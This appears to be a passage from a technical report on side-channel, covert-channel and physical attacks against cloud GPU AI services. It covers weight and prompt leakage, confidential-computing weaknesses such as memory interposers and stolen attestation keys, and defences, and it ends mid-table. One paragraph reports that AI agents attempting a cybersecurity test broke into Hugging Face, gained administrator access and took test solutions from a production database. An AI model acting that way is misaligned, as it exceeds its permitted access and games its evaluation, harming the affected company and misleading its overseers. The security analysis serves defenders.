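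Activity from other tenants does not always help hide the victim. The covert channel that Zhang and colleagues built between MIG instances kept working at almost the same rate while another tenant trained a model. Song and colleagues could still distinguish their controlled test workloads perfectly while other programs used the processor's memory heavily. When they tested a real language model on an idle server, they detected none of its 30 active periods at first, but detected all 30 after adding memory traffic of their own.

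More activity did not always produce a usable signal. Song and colleagues also ran up to four copies of a production serving system at once. Together the copies wrote to main memory 68% of the time, compared with 6% for one copy, but the attacker still could not detect them because the total amount of data was small. A 7-billion-weight model that kept much of its data in main memory was also undetectable, because it took about 1.3 seconds to produce each token and its memory traffic was too spread out over time.

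A busy service is least likely to meet the condition that it handles one request at a time. When requests overlap, an attacker may still see the total activity, but none of these studies has demonstrated a method for assigning parts of it to individual answers.

### How much data could leak

The rate of a channel sets a minimum time for sending a secret through it:

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

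One terabyte can hold a trillion 8-bit weights, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A prompt is far smaller. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify each token, so a 200-token prompt takes up at most 3,400 bits. The table applies these sizes to four covert channels. The 8-gigabyte column is for a small language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights.

| Channel | Bits per second | 200-token prompt | 8 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
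|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory, between GPUs (Song and colleagues) | 20 | 170 seconds | 101 years | 12,700 years |
| Migration counters, between MIG instances (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 8,500 | 0.4 seconds | 87 days | 30 years |
| Address translation, between MIG instances (Zhang and colleagues) | 31,000 | 0.1 seconds | 24 days | 8 years |
| Links between GPUs (*NVBleed*) | 70,600 | 0.05 seconds | 10 days | 3.6 years |

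These times ignore transmission errors. Correcting the errors would add at least 13% to the times for the 8,500-bit channel and 38% to those for *NVBleed*. But an attacker with programs on many servers could send a different part of the model from each. With 100 pairs of programs, a 30-year transfer would take less than four months.

Dutta and colleagues' cache channel would be much faster. It would send a terabyte in about three days at its stated speed, or 23 days if that speed should have been given in megabits rather than megabytes. However, it would not normally work between customers with separate virtual machines.

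All of these covert channels need a cooperating program on the victim's side that can already read the secret. Such a program could usually send the data over the internet much faster, so the channels are useful only if the victim blocks or closely watches outgoing traffic. In that case, an encryption key is a better target than a large model, because a 256-bit key takes about 13 seconds to send at 20 bits per second.

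An observer learns far less without a cooperating program to encode secrets for it, because it gets only what the victim's computation happens to reveal. In one test by Song and colleagues, a single measurement gave 0.86 of a possible 2.32 bits of information about how much memory the victim was using. The length of an answer between 1 and 4,096 tokens carries at most 12 bits, however fast the channel is. The observer learns nothing about weights that do not affect timing, no matter how long it measures.

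The calculation does not apply to hardware flaws that let an attacker read memory directly. Lin and colleagues reached roughly 180 megabytes per second through corrupted GPU page tables. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about an hour and a half.

### Easier ways to get the same secrets

Attackers have other options, some much simpler than side channels. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 GPU clouds for outdated software and configuration mistakes between April and July 2026. They used only flaws that were already public, some more than three years old. On several clouds, they broke out of a container and gained full control of the virtual machine or server underneath.

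In the worst case, a provider's cluster software was more than two years out of date and its internal controls were reachable from the internet. The team built an attack in an afternoon that ran code in another tenant's environment, and tested it on a second account of their own. They warned that anyone on the cluster could have read the traffic of the company selling access to open models there, and might have been able to change its answers.

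Another provider gave the researchers a monitoring dashboard whose access key could read every tenant's records. The tenants included banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The records showed GPU use, the number of requests to each language model and the time each model took to produce its first token. Side-channel attacks try to estimate this kind of information from noisy measurements, but the misconfigured key exposed the exact values.

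These examples are the most alarming from the tests, so they don't describe a typical provider. SemiAnalysis also rates cloud companies for a living and has a commercial interest in finding differences between them. But the tests covered real services, and Nanos and colleagues say the providers either confirmed the fixes or let the team verify them. For a customer of a poorly run cloud, side channels are a minor concern compared with flaws like these.

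Attackers can also use stolen credentials. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nanos and colleagues recount that the agents were OpenAI models trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. They uploaded a file that made one of Hugging Face's servers return its stored credentials, and within days they had administrator access to several clusters. The agents took test solutions from a production database without having to measure anything about the hardware.

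An insider may need even less effort. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave full access to every server. An employee who obtained that key could copy a model's weights directly, unless the customer had some protection against the provider.

Copying a model through its answers requires only a customer account, though it may take a very large number of paid queries. The copy may be good enough for someone who wants a similar product. Side channels are more useful for learning things the answers do not reveal, such as another customer's prompt.

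### Real attacks and the case for caution

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using a hardware side channel to attack an AI service. The published attacks are demonstrations, usually by researchers who controlled both the attacking and the victim programs. The lack of confirmed cases is consistent with criminals preferring easier methods, but it is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an attacker who only times their own program leaves little for the victim to notice. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the victim's language model produced 3.06 tokens per second whether or not the attacker was taking measurements.

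Companies that make or rent out hardware have tended to rank the risk low. NVIDIA did not treat the leak that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found as a security issue. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues write in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (2025) that cloud companies still doubted whether attackers could reach a chosen victim and overcome the noise. The Cloud Run results show that attackers can do both against one kind of service running on ordinary processors, but the doubts are still reasonable for GPUs.

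Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, take the opposite view and call the theft of weights from shared or third-party hardware a "practical risk". They note that a model stays in GPU memory, unchanged, for as long as the service runs. Serving software also stores the weights in large, regular blocks, so an attacker who obtains a raw copy of the memory can work out which parts belong to which layer. This is a good reason to worry about anyone who can read the memory or record the traffic between chips. It is a weaker reason to worry about an ordinary customer sharing the hardware, because the two main attacks they cite require, by their own account, either access to the PCIe connection or control of a machine's drivers.

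RAND, an American research institute, plans for stronger attackers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five security levels by the attacker that a company should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional attackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
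| 5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different attackers. A criminal who can use a stolen password has no reason to spend months studying a GPU's address translation. A state might do so if the target had blocked easier attacks. It could also combine a side channel with other methods, such as bribing a technician to attach a probe or planting a program that sends out a key. A state can also afford to rent thousands of GPUs for the chance of sharing a machine with a particular victim.

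A company that still runs outdated container software will prevent more harm by fixing that software than by removing a timing signal. A laboratory aiming for RAND's fourth or fifth security level also has to consider side channels, especially those that people with physical access can exploit. Its users could be exposed even if its weights stay safe, because a prompt is small enough to leak through a slow channel.

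## Does confidential computing stop the leakage?

Confidential computing aims to hide a customer's weights and prompts from the server's operator by running the customer's work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). It protects against direct reading but leaves most timing and power signals in place. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat it with equipment costing less than $1,000.

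### Encryption, isolation and attestation

TEEs for cloud AI usually protect a whole virtual machine, as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own key, which it uses to encrypt data going to main memory and decrypt data coming back. The hypervisor still starts and schedules the virtual machine, but it does not have the key. Intel's older SGX protects only a selected part of a program, called an enclave.

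A customer cannot see whether the operator has switched this protection on, so the customer's software requests an attestation, a signed report of what is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) traces how attestation works on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each chip. The chip derives a second key from that secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses it to sign a report with 64 records, each containing a fingerprint of a component or setting. The customer's software should send a model or data only after checking that the signature leads back to NVIDIA and that the fingerprints match approved versions.

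The attestation report can be trusted only while the signing keys stay secret. Anyone who steals a key can sign a false report that the customer's software will accept.

### The path of a prompt

A user's prompt normally reaches the confidential virtual machine over an encrypted network connection. Software inside the machine decrypts it and prepares it for the model. The GPU cannot read the machine's private memory, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the data reaches it instead. The driver encrypts the data again and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the data from there, decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer by encrypting the PCIe link itself, if the processor supports this.

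The GPU needs the prompt and the weights in plain text to compute with them. It keeps them in a protected region of its memory, behind a firewall that stops the host from reading them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues scanned the GPU's control registers from the host to test this firewall. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA publishes no full description of these registers, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the exposed ones matter.

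| Where the data is | Protection | What an observer may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | Encryption | Packet sizes and timing |
| Processor caches | Access controls; the data is in plain text | Which parts of the cache the program uses |
| Main memory | Encryption | Addresses, order of access and whether a value has changed, for someone with a probe on the memory bus |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Encryption and a check against tampering | Size and timing of transfers |
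| GPU chip and its memory | Firewall; the data is in plain text | Power draw and running time |
| Links between GPUs | Encryption on Blackwell, none on the older Hopper GPUs | On Hopper, the data itself, for someone able to tap the links |

Some driver messages leak more than their size. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the queue information readable, so the host can follow the commands' progress. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took much longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, so a transfer's duration roughly indicates its size.

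These were the driver's own management transfers. Prompts and weights travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, and the team could only speculate about how it protects them. NVIDIA encrypts with AES-GCM, which does not change the length of a message, so the host can probably see how much data moves even if it cannot read the data.

### What the manufacturers exclude

In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) promises that software attackers cannot read protected memory, alter it unnoticed, or replace it with an older copy. Against physical attacks, it promises only "partial" confidentiality and no protection against replacement with an older copy. Partial confidentiality means that the encryption should protect the data from someone who sees the encrypted memory once, for example after forcing a restart, but not from someone who watches it change.

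Intel also acknowledges that Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload can reveal how a protected program uses its data. One of Intel's own safeguards can make these attacks more precise, down to a single cache line. Intel leaves it to software to avoid choosing memory addresses based on secret data. (The paper recommends "data/secret dependent memory accesses", which must be a slip, since those cause the leak.) A language model makes such secret-dependent accesses when it looks up tokens on the processor.

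AMD excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's guarantees. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, but its stated goals include preventing data leaks through devices inserted on the PCIe or main-memory connections. NVIDIA can encrypt PCIe traffic itself, but it depends on Intel or AMD to protect main memory, and neither company guarantees protection against such devices. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper could expect more protection than the whole system provides.

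The white paper's section on side channels covers the server's management processor and a debugging port. NVIDIA restricts both and switches off the GPU's performance counters in the normal confidential mode. Neither that section nor the one on counters covers power draw or request timing.

### How encrypted memory reveals changes

The memory encryption in current server TEEs is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted data). In the form given by Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, the ciphertext is

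*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *T*(*a*)) ⊕ *T*(*a*)

where *v* is a 16-byte block of data, *a* its address, *T*(*a*) a mask calculated from the address and *P* the encryption function. The symbol ⊕ stands for a simple way of combining two strings of bits. Nothing in the formula changes over time. If a program writes 0, then 0 again, then 7 to one address, an observer sees the same ciphertext twice and then a different one. The observer learns when the value changed without decrypting anything.

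A counter that changed with every write would remove the pattern, but the processor would need extra memory to store the counters and extra time to read them. Designers accepted deterministic encryption so that they could protect very large memories.

Neural networks write many intermediate results to the same addresses. ReLU, a common function in these networks, replaces every negative number with zero, which makes repeated values more likely. Where the repeats occur depends on the weights and the input, even though the program's instructions and addresses stay the same. The earlier argument that weights do not leak because they do not affect execution fails here, since the observer sees traces of the values themselves.

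*HyperTheft* trains a network that takes the pattern of repeats from a victim's run and produces weights for a substitute that does the same job. It does not recover the victim's exact weights. The attacker needs to know only the victim's type of input and type of task. Across more than 8,000 generated sets of weights, the substitutes were right on 77% to 97% of test cases. For a task with more than two classes, the attack builds a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, so 77% accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, because guessing gets half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right.

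*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, recovered the networks' inputs. It tested 13 networks on images and videos, in more than 100 combinations of network, data, software and attacker's knowledge. The success rate was above 90% in half of these combinations. A recovery counted as a success if the picture looked the same as the original, even if the pixels weren't identical. The team also trained a substitute network on recovered training images, and it agreed with the victim network more than 98% of the time.

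Manufacturers have responded by hiding the ciphertext from the host's software. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature for this, and Intel's TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read a protected machine's memory. Neither measure helps against someone who reads the memory bus directly. *Cipherfix*, a study of software defences, reports that even code whose running time does not depend on the secret does not remove the leak.

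Both attacks target neural networks that run on a CPU. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the intermediate results stay inside the GPU package, where the host cannot see them, even encrypted. The PCIe encryption also uses a different starting value for each message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. Ciphertext side channels are therefore a much smaller threat to a language model that runs entirely on a GPU, though they could still expose text that the CPU handles before and after the model runs.

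### Cheap devices on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. In 2025, three sets of results showed that these devices could be cheap.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, records encrypted traffic without changing it. The attacker builds a dictionary that links ciphertexts to known values, then uses it to read secrets. Intel (2025) confirmed that the method could reach SGX's attestation keys.

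Battering RAM changes the traffic so that two addresses lead to the same piece of memory, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an address they control. BadRAM, an earlier attack from some of the same researchers, used similar false addresses and required equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with firmware checks. TU Graz's talk announcement *Past the Perimeter* (2026) explains that Battering RAM defeats those checks by creating the false addresses while the machine is running.

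In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system, which a server's operator already does.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | What it broke |
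|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |

The WireTap and Battering RAM costs come from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025).

TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for AI services because it extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. Chuang and colleagues could use this key to sign false reports for any machine. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, then ran a language-model application that passed NVIDIA's attestation without any TEE protection. A user who had checked the reports carefully would still have sent private prompts to an exposed machine.

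A dishonest provider could buy one genuine machine, extract a key from it and use the key to vouch for unprotected servers elsewhere. It would not need to open up the servers in its data centre, so the need for physical access is less of an obstacle than it seems.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both reply that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update could not change the memory encryption in current processors. Intel says that a stronger mode, available on some recent processors, can help against false addresses like those in Battering RAM. That mode would not stop an attacker who only records traffic.

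The more useful fix is to check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services are introducing lists of individual processors known to be in secure locations, or proofs that a machine belongs to a particular cloud. These checks would stop an attacker from using a stolen key to pass off an unknown machine as trusted. They also require customers to place some trust in the company that runs the building, which customers had hoped to avoid.

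### Attacks from the host's software

A malicious operator can mount stronger side-channel attacks than a co-tenant can, because the operator controls when the protected program runs and how the system manages its memory. On SGX, for example, the operating system can interrupt an enclave after each instruction. *DNN Latency Sequencing* used this single-stepping to recover the architectures of networks inside enclaves.

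Weights can leak to such an operator too. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered them by watching which parts of memory a network used. The attack exploited activation functions, which are applied after each layer's multiplications and can read different parts of memory for different values.

TDX has had similar problems. Gu, Valdez and colleagues list several attacks on it, including TELESCOPE, a 2026 attack that leaks data through performance counters on a neighbouring processor core. They warn that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because that machine holds the data and controls the GPU.

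It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) surveyed confidential computing for AI agents in *When Agents Handle Secrets* and found that nobody had systematically studied TEE side channels specific to these models. The gaps include the KV cache, speculative decoding and attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Speculative decoding and KV-cache reuse already leak through response times outside a TEE, so there is little reason to assume they are safe inside one.

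### The slowdown

Confidential computing slows ordinary text generation only slightly. Forough and colleagues cite an overhead of 4% to 8% on the H100, but caution that this figure comes from specific workloads and that most benchmarks have used models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

Most of the slowdown appears to come from moving data, since the GPU computes on plaintext at its normal speed. A prompt is only a few kilobytes, but loading a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights requires an encrypted transfer of 16 gigabytes. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites one study that identified data transfer as an important source of overhead, and another in which swapping models was slower with protection on. A service that keeps its KV cache in main memory would probably also slow down more than one that keeps everything on the GPU.

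NVIDIA reports "minimal" overhead in its own tests of the Qwen 3.5 model on Blackwell. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* page claims that a whole rack of its newer Rubin GPUs runs nearly as fast with encryption as without it. Both claims come from the vendor, but they fit the explanation that the overhead comes mainly from data transfer, which the newer hardware handles better.

Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which only 18% said their organisation used confidential computing in production, while another 57% said theirs was testing it.

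### Which attacks a TEE stops

The table shows how these protections affect attacks from earlier sections. Most entries are deduced from how the protections work, because few researchers have repeated the attacks against a confidential GPU.

| Attack | Effect of a TEE | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator copies weights or prompts from memory | Stops it, unless the TEE itself fails | The host sees only encrypted memory and cannot get past the GPU's firewall |
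| Another tenant reads memory through a flaw in the hypervisor | Should stop it | The hypervisor has no key to the victim's memory |
| Someone copies weights from PCIe traffic | Stops it | The data crosses the link in encrypted form |
| Tenants on one GPU spy on each other | Avoids it | NVIDIA's confidential modes give each virtual machine whole GPUs |
| A tenant on another GPU measures delays in main memory | Does not stop it | Encrypted requests still wait in the same queues |
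| Someone measures the GPU's power draw | Does not stop it | The GPU still does the same work |
| A customer measures response times | Does not stop it | The serving software takes the same shortcuts |

Bounce buffers could even add to the delays in main memory, because data passes through it an extra time on its way to the GPU.

If a provider runs one serving system for all its customers inside a TEE, every customer's text is inside the same protected area. The hardware keeps the operator out, but it cannot separate one customer's cached prompts from another's, so response times can still leak information between customers.

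## Which other defences work, and what do they cost?

Confidential computing does not stop secrets from leaking through delays, power draw and response times, so defenders need other protections. A defence can stop the leak at any step between the secret and the attacker's measurement. Restricting the measurement is usually the least burdensome option, but attackers have often found another way to measure the same thing.

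### Keeping tenants on separate hardware

A customer who rents a whole server shares no cache, memory controller or GPU with other customers. This stops every attack that requires sharing a machine with the victim, including undiscovered ones. However, a customer whose model fits on one GPU would have to pay for all eight in a typical server. Renting a whole server also doesn't protect users of a hosted model from each other, because their requests still share the model and its queue.

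A provider can instead divide a shared hardware component among tenants. With page colouring, for example, the operating system gives each tenant only memory addresses that map to that tenant's own cache sets, so Prime+Probe cannot reach another tenant's sets. But a tenant limited to half of the cache can also use only half of the memory. Hong and colleagues noted in 2018 that defences of this kind had not been widely adopted because they slow programs down.

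Dividing one part of the hardware between users is not enough if other parts still leak information. For example, researchers got around MIG's divided cache by using address translation and memory barriers. Kim and colleagues expect MIG to stop their time-slicing attack, provided the attacker cannot run programs inside the victim's instance.

Keeping tenants on different memory controllers almost eliminated the delay that Song and colleagues measured on a server with two processors. In a less carefully controlled test on a rented server, it also reduced the attacker's ability to tell an active victim from an idle one, from 0.955 to 0.551, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

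The researchers did not measure the drawbacks of this defence. The provider has to know how each server is wired and has fewer places to put a new customer. A server with two processors may allow only two separate groups, so the provider might not be able to fully separate eight customers with one GPU each. Programs also take longer to access memory attached to the other processor.

Copying data through an intermediate buffer might help too. In one test, these transfers caused no clear slowdown for the attacker to measure. Confidential virtual machines already use such buffers, so they may be less exposed to this attack than their extra memory traffic suggests.

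### Making every run look the same

If every possible secret produces exactly the same execution, an observer learns nothing about the secret, however long they measure. In the inequality from the first section, *I*(*S*; *E*) is then zero, so *I*(*S*; *O*) must be zero as well. Noise reduces what each reading reveals, but rarely to zero, so an attacker can usually learn more by taking more readings.

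Padding every answer to the maximum length stops the running time from revealing the true length, but it can greatly increase the work. If the maximum is 4,096 tokens, a 200-token answer takes about 20 times as much work. Padding each answer up to the next of five lengths (256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens) takes less work. Answers longer than 256 tokens then take less than twice the work, and the padded length reveals at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits instead of 12. The chip has to do real work for the padding, because if the service only delayed its reply, a neighbour measuring memory traffic could still see when the real answer ended.

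Song and colleagues tested footprint flattening, a form of padding in which the victim touches extra memory so that its footprint always looks large. Their adaptive attacker knew about the defence and retrained on measurements taken while it was running. Without padding, the attacker distinguished small footprints from large ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.96. This fell to 0.70 with 64 mebibytes of padding and to 0.47, no better than guessing, with 256 mebibytes. The uncertainty range for the last figure is 0.35 to 0.56, so a small leak could remain.

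Flattening would not necessarily hide the length of a language model's answers. That attack relies on how long the memory traffic lasts, so the victim would have to keep the traffic going after each answer ended. It would also have to keep the data rate constant, since that affects the delay too. The extra traffic probably also makes it easier to tell that the victim is active. Song and colleagues did not measure the defence's effect on speed or energy use, and they do not claim that the effect is small.

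They also suggest using larger memory pages, which would reduce the number of address translations. Covering 256 mebibytes takes 65,536 pages of 4 kibibytes but only 128 pages of 2 mebibytes. When they switched the processor to larger pages, the signal stayed the same, but they could not confirm that the IOMMU was using them too.

Constant-time code runs the same instructions and reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. For example, a program can calculate the results of both branches and keep the one it needs. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) applies this to five activation functions, including ReLU. It uses formulas with a fixed number of steps and equalises the number of clock cycles. This is feasible on a microcontroller but much harder on a cloud GPU, where caches and other programs also affect the timing.

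An operator could protect a language model's token lookups in a similar way, by using every row of the token table each time instead of only the row needed. In a model with 8 billion weights and a table of 128,000 rows with 4,096 numbers each, the table holds about 0.5 billion numbers, so using all of it for every token would add roughly 7% to the model's arithmetic. This overhead is modest if the lookup runs on the same chip as the rest of the model.

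For time-sliced GPUs, Kim and colleagues suggest turns of equal length, so that a spy always waits the same time. The GPU would then have to stay idle whenever a program finished early. With turns of 2 milliseconds, a program that needed only 0.5 milliseconds would leave the GPU idle for three-quarters of its turn.

A chip's power draw depends on the values it processes, so constant-time code does not hide them. Masking splits each secret number into random parts that add up to it, and the chip computes with the parts separately. A weight of 7 might become 12 and −5 in one run and 3 and 4 in the next, so the power needed for either part alone reveals little about the weight. *Double Strike* (2026) explains that masking can make security provable but the overhead grows quadratically. Multiplying two numbers that are each split into three parts, for example, takes nine multiplications. Some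 defences with less overhead use approximate arithmetic instead, which neural networks tolerate well, but *Double Strike* presents an attack that breaks these defences.

### Adding noise

DeepRecon, the 2018 cache attack by Hong and colleagues, does not reveal which program called a library function. As a defence, the team ran tiny decoy networks beside ResNet50 so that the attacker would also count the decoys' calls.

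| Decoy network | Errors in the attacker's counts | Running time of ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 17.88 seconds |
| One convolutional layer | 1,282 | 23.79 seconds (33% longer) |
| One convolutional layer and one ReLU layer | 1,612 | 23.85 seconds (33% longer) |
| Two convolutional layers, two ReLU layers and one merge | 2,211 | 26.26 seconds (47% longer) |

The error counts overstate the protection. The simplest decoy has no ReLU layer, so the attacker still counted 47 ReLU operations on average, close to the true 49. This count was also the most useful one for recognising which network was running. The larger decoys hid it too, but the team did not test an attacker who had studied the decoys and could correct for them.

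They also rearranged the first three blocks of ResNet50 into separate paths that the software could compute in a random order. This slowed the network by 34%, about as much as the simplest decoy did, but it caused only 29 errors and so hid far less.

In 2020, Hong and colleagues raised the more basic objection that an attacker can cancel out the random changes these defences make by observing many runs, even though the changes can confuse an attacker who sees only one. With decoys, for example, the attacker can look for sequences of operations that keep recurring and use them to reconstruct the victim's network.

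The same problem affects noise in timing measurements. If single readings have a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* independent readings has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. For a shift of *d* to stand out by *z* standard errors, the attacker needs

*n* = (*zσ* / *d*)²

readings. Take the 80-nanosecond delay that Song and colleagues measured, and suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 800 nanoseconds. To get a shift of four standard errors, the attacker needs (4 × 800 / 80)² = 1,600 readings. Doubling the noise raises this to 6,400. In one of the team's tests, the attacker took about 340 readings per second beside a busy neighbour. At that rate, the extra noise would increase the wait from about 5 seconds to 19.

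Noise better protects a secret that appears only once. An answer that takes two seconds would give this attacker only 680 readings, whereas the attacker can keep measuring a model's architecture for days because it stays the same for every request. The formula also assumes a stable baseline, but the baseline drifted in these experiments, and simple averaging does not remove drift.

A disturbance that follows a fixed, public rule is easier to defeat because the attacker can train with it in place. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested such a defence at three strengths. At the strongest setting, retraining raised the attack's accuracy from 45.5% to 56.5% for the ViT-L/16 network. At the two weaker settings, the defence barely affected even an attacker who did not retrain. The paper recommends a fresh, secret pattern for each run. That would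 prevent the attacker from learning one fixed pattern, but the attacker might still succeed by averaging over many runs.

### Restricting what an attacker can measure

NVIDIA's restriction on performance counters took away some of the easiest measurements, but it also made performance tuning harder for developers. Limiting how often a program can read the counters is not enough. In *NVBleed*, an attacker limited to one reading per second could still tell which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 40%, compared with about 2% for guessing.

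The paper reports a score above 83% from timing alone, without access to the counters. That result probably comes from tests where the attacker and victim shared a link, because timing revealed nothing when their data travelled over different links.

Coarser clocks have a similar weakness. An 80-nanosecond delay in a single read is too short to show on a clock that ticks once per microsecond, but over 1,000 reads in a row it adds up to 80 microseconds, which is easy to detect. An attacker can also build a substitute clock, for example by running a second thread that only counts. Removing precise clocks altogether would affect customers who need to time their own programs.

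The recent attacks by Kim, Gu, Song and their colleagues on time slicing, MIG and main memory need a way to measure time, but they don't need performance counters or power readings. *Invalidate+Compare*, which attacks the GPU's data cache, does not need a clock, and neither does the side channel in *Memory DisOrder* (2026), which relies on changes in the order of memory operations. Customers who time a hosted model's responses use their own clocks, which the provider cannot control.

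Providers could also try to detect attackers. Detectors commonly look for unusual numbers of cache misses or similar hardware events. Kim and colleagues expect such detectors to miss their attack, because its empty loop makes little use of shared hardware.

### Scrambling a model's layout in memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, defends against an attacker who has already copied raw GPU memory or recorded the traffic on the PCIe link. To rebuild a model from this data, the attacker relies on the model's layers being in order and stored in neighbouring 2-megabyte pages.

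CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and moves the pages holding their weights to random places in GPU memory. The serving software keeps working because it uses virtual addresses, and the GPU's page tables record where each page is. CloakLM can repeat the shuffle while the model is running. It also sends harmless data over PCIe to leave an attacker less bandwidth for copying the weights.

With CloakLM, the share of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) stored in neighbouring pages fell from 91% to 2%. Without CloakLM, the team could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. They grouped neighbouring pages and tried different orders until the model produced a known correct output. With CloakLM, this failed for as little as 64 megabytes, which fills 32 pages and has 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) possible page orders. The extra PCIe traffic also increased the time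 to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The evidence for shuffling is weaker for recorded PCIe traffic, because the team simulated the recording in software and tested it on a simple two-class image classifier. Shuffling reduced the rebuilt network's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing.

Jain and colleagues did not test CloakLM against an attack designed to defeat it. A careful attacker would not guess page orders at random. Because the weights inside each page stay in their original order, an attacker could probably match many pages to a public model if the victim had customised one. NVIDIA's GPUs also keep their page tables in GPU memory, so a complete copy of that memory may include the information needed to undo the shuffle. Jain and colleagues exclude timing attacks and attackers who can read that information, and they aim to make theft harder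 rather than impossible.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the time for each step of text generation. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The paper describes the overhead of reshuffling every 1,000 steps as negligible, but that may depend on the model. If each step takes 0.02 seconds and work stops during the shuffle, the pauses would add about 7% to the running time.

The extra PCIe traffic also adds 9.1 seconds to loading the model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds to loading one with 30 billion. The paper gives this as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which matches those figures only if each weight takes one byte. A service that keeps part of its model in main memory could slow down more, because it needs the PCIe link while the model runs.

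### Finding leaks before release

Developers can also test software for leaks. *Owl* (2024), by Zhao, Xue and colleagues, presents a tool that records which functions a CUDA program launches on the GPU, which instructions its threads run and which memory addresses they use. In tests, the tool ran each program 100 times with the same input and 100 times with random inputs. The runs with the same input show how much the program varies by itself, for instance because it uses random numbers. If the runs with random inputs vary differently, the input is probably affecting the execution.

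To compare the two groups, the tool finds the largest gap between their distributions:

*D* = max |*F*<sub>fixed</sub>(*t*) − *F*<sub>random</sub>(*t*)|

where *F*(*t*) is the share of values that are no greater than *t*. Suppose an instruction uses an address below 1,000 in 50% of the runs with the same input and 80% of the runs with random inputs. The gap there is 0.3. With 100 values in each group, any gap above about 0.19 counts as a leak at the 95% confidence level.

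The tool reported 27 leaks in the PyTorch functions tested, and the researchers confirmed 22 of them by hand. One was in code that converts arrays of numbers for output. This code launches extra GPU functions unless the numbers are all zero. Most of the functions had no leaks, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary matrix arithmetic runs the same way whatever the values are. The tool also reported 143 leaks in nvJPEG, NVIDIA's closed-source image software, but the researchers could not check them without the source code. Testing one PyTorch function took about 2.5 to 3.5 hours.

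These results do not show how many leaks the tool missed. The tool cannot find a leak that none of its test inputs trigger. It also does not cover PCIe transfers or delays caused by programs queueing for hardware, so it would not reveal the main-memory attack by Song and colleagues. Because it works by finding differences between inputs, it can miss leaks of a model's architecture, which stays the same for every input.

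Tools for ordinary processor code have advanced further. Maier, Golay and Duc (2026) tested one on a benchmark that included real cryptographic software. The tool found all 98 timing leaks and confirmed 97 of them with little manual work. Such tools might help developers check the code that handles a language model's text on the processor.

| Defence | What it protects against | Cost | Who must deploy it | Tested against an adaptive attacker? |
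|---|---|---|---|---|
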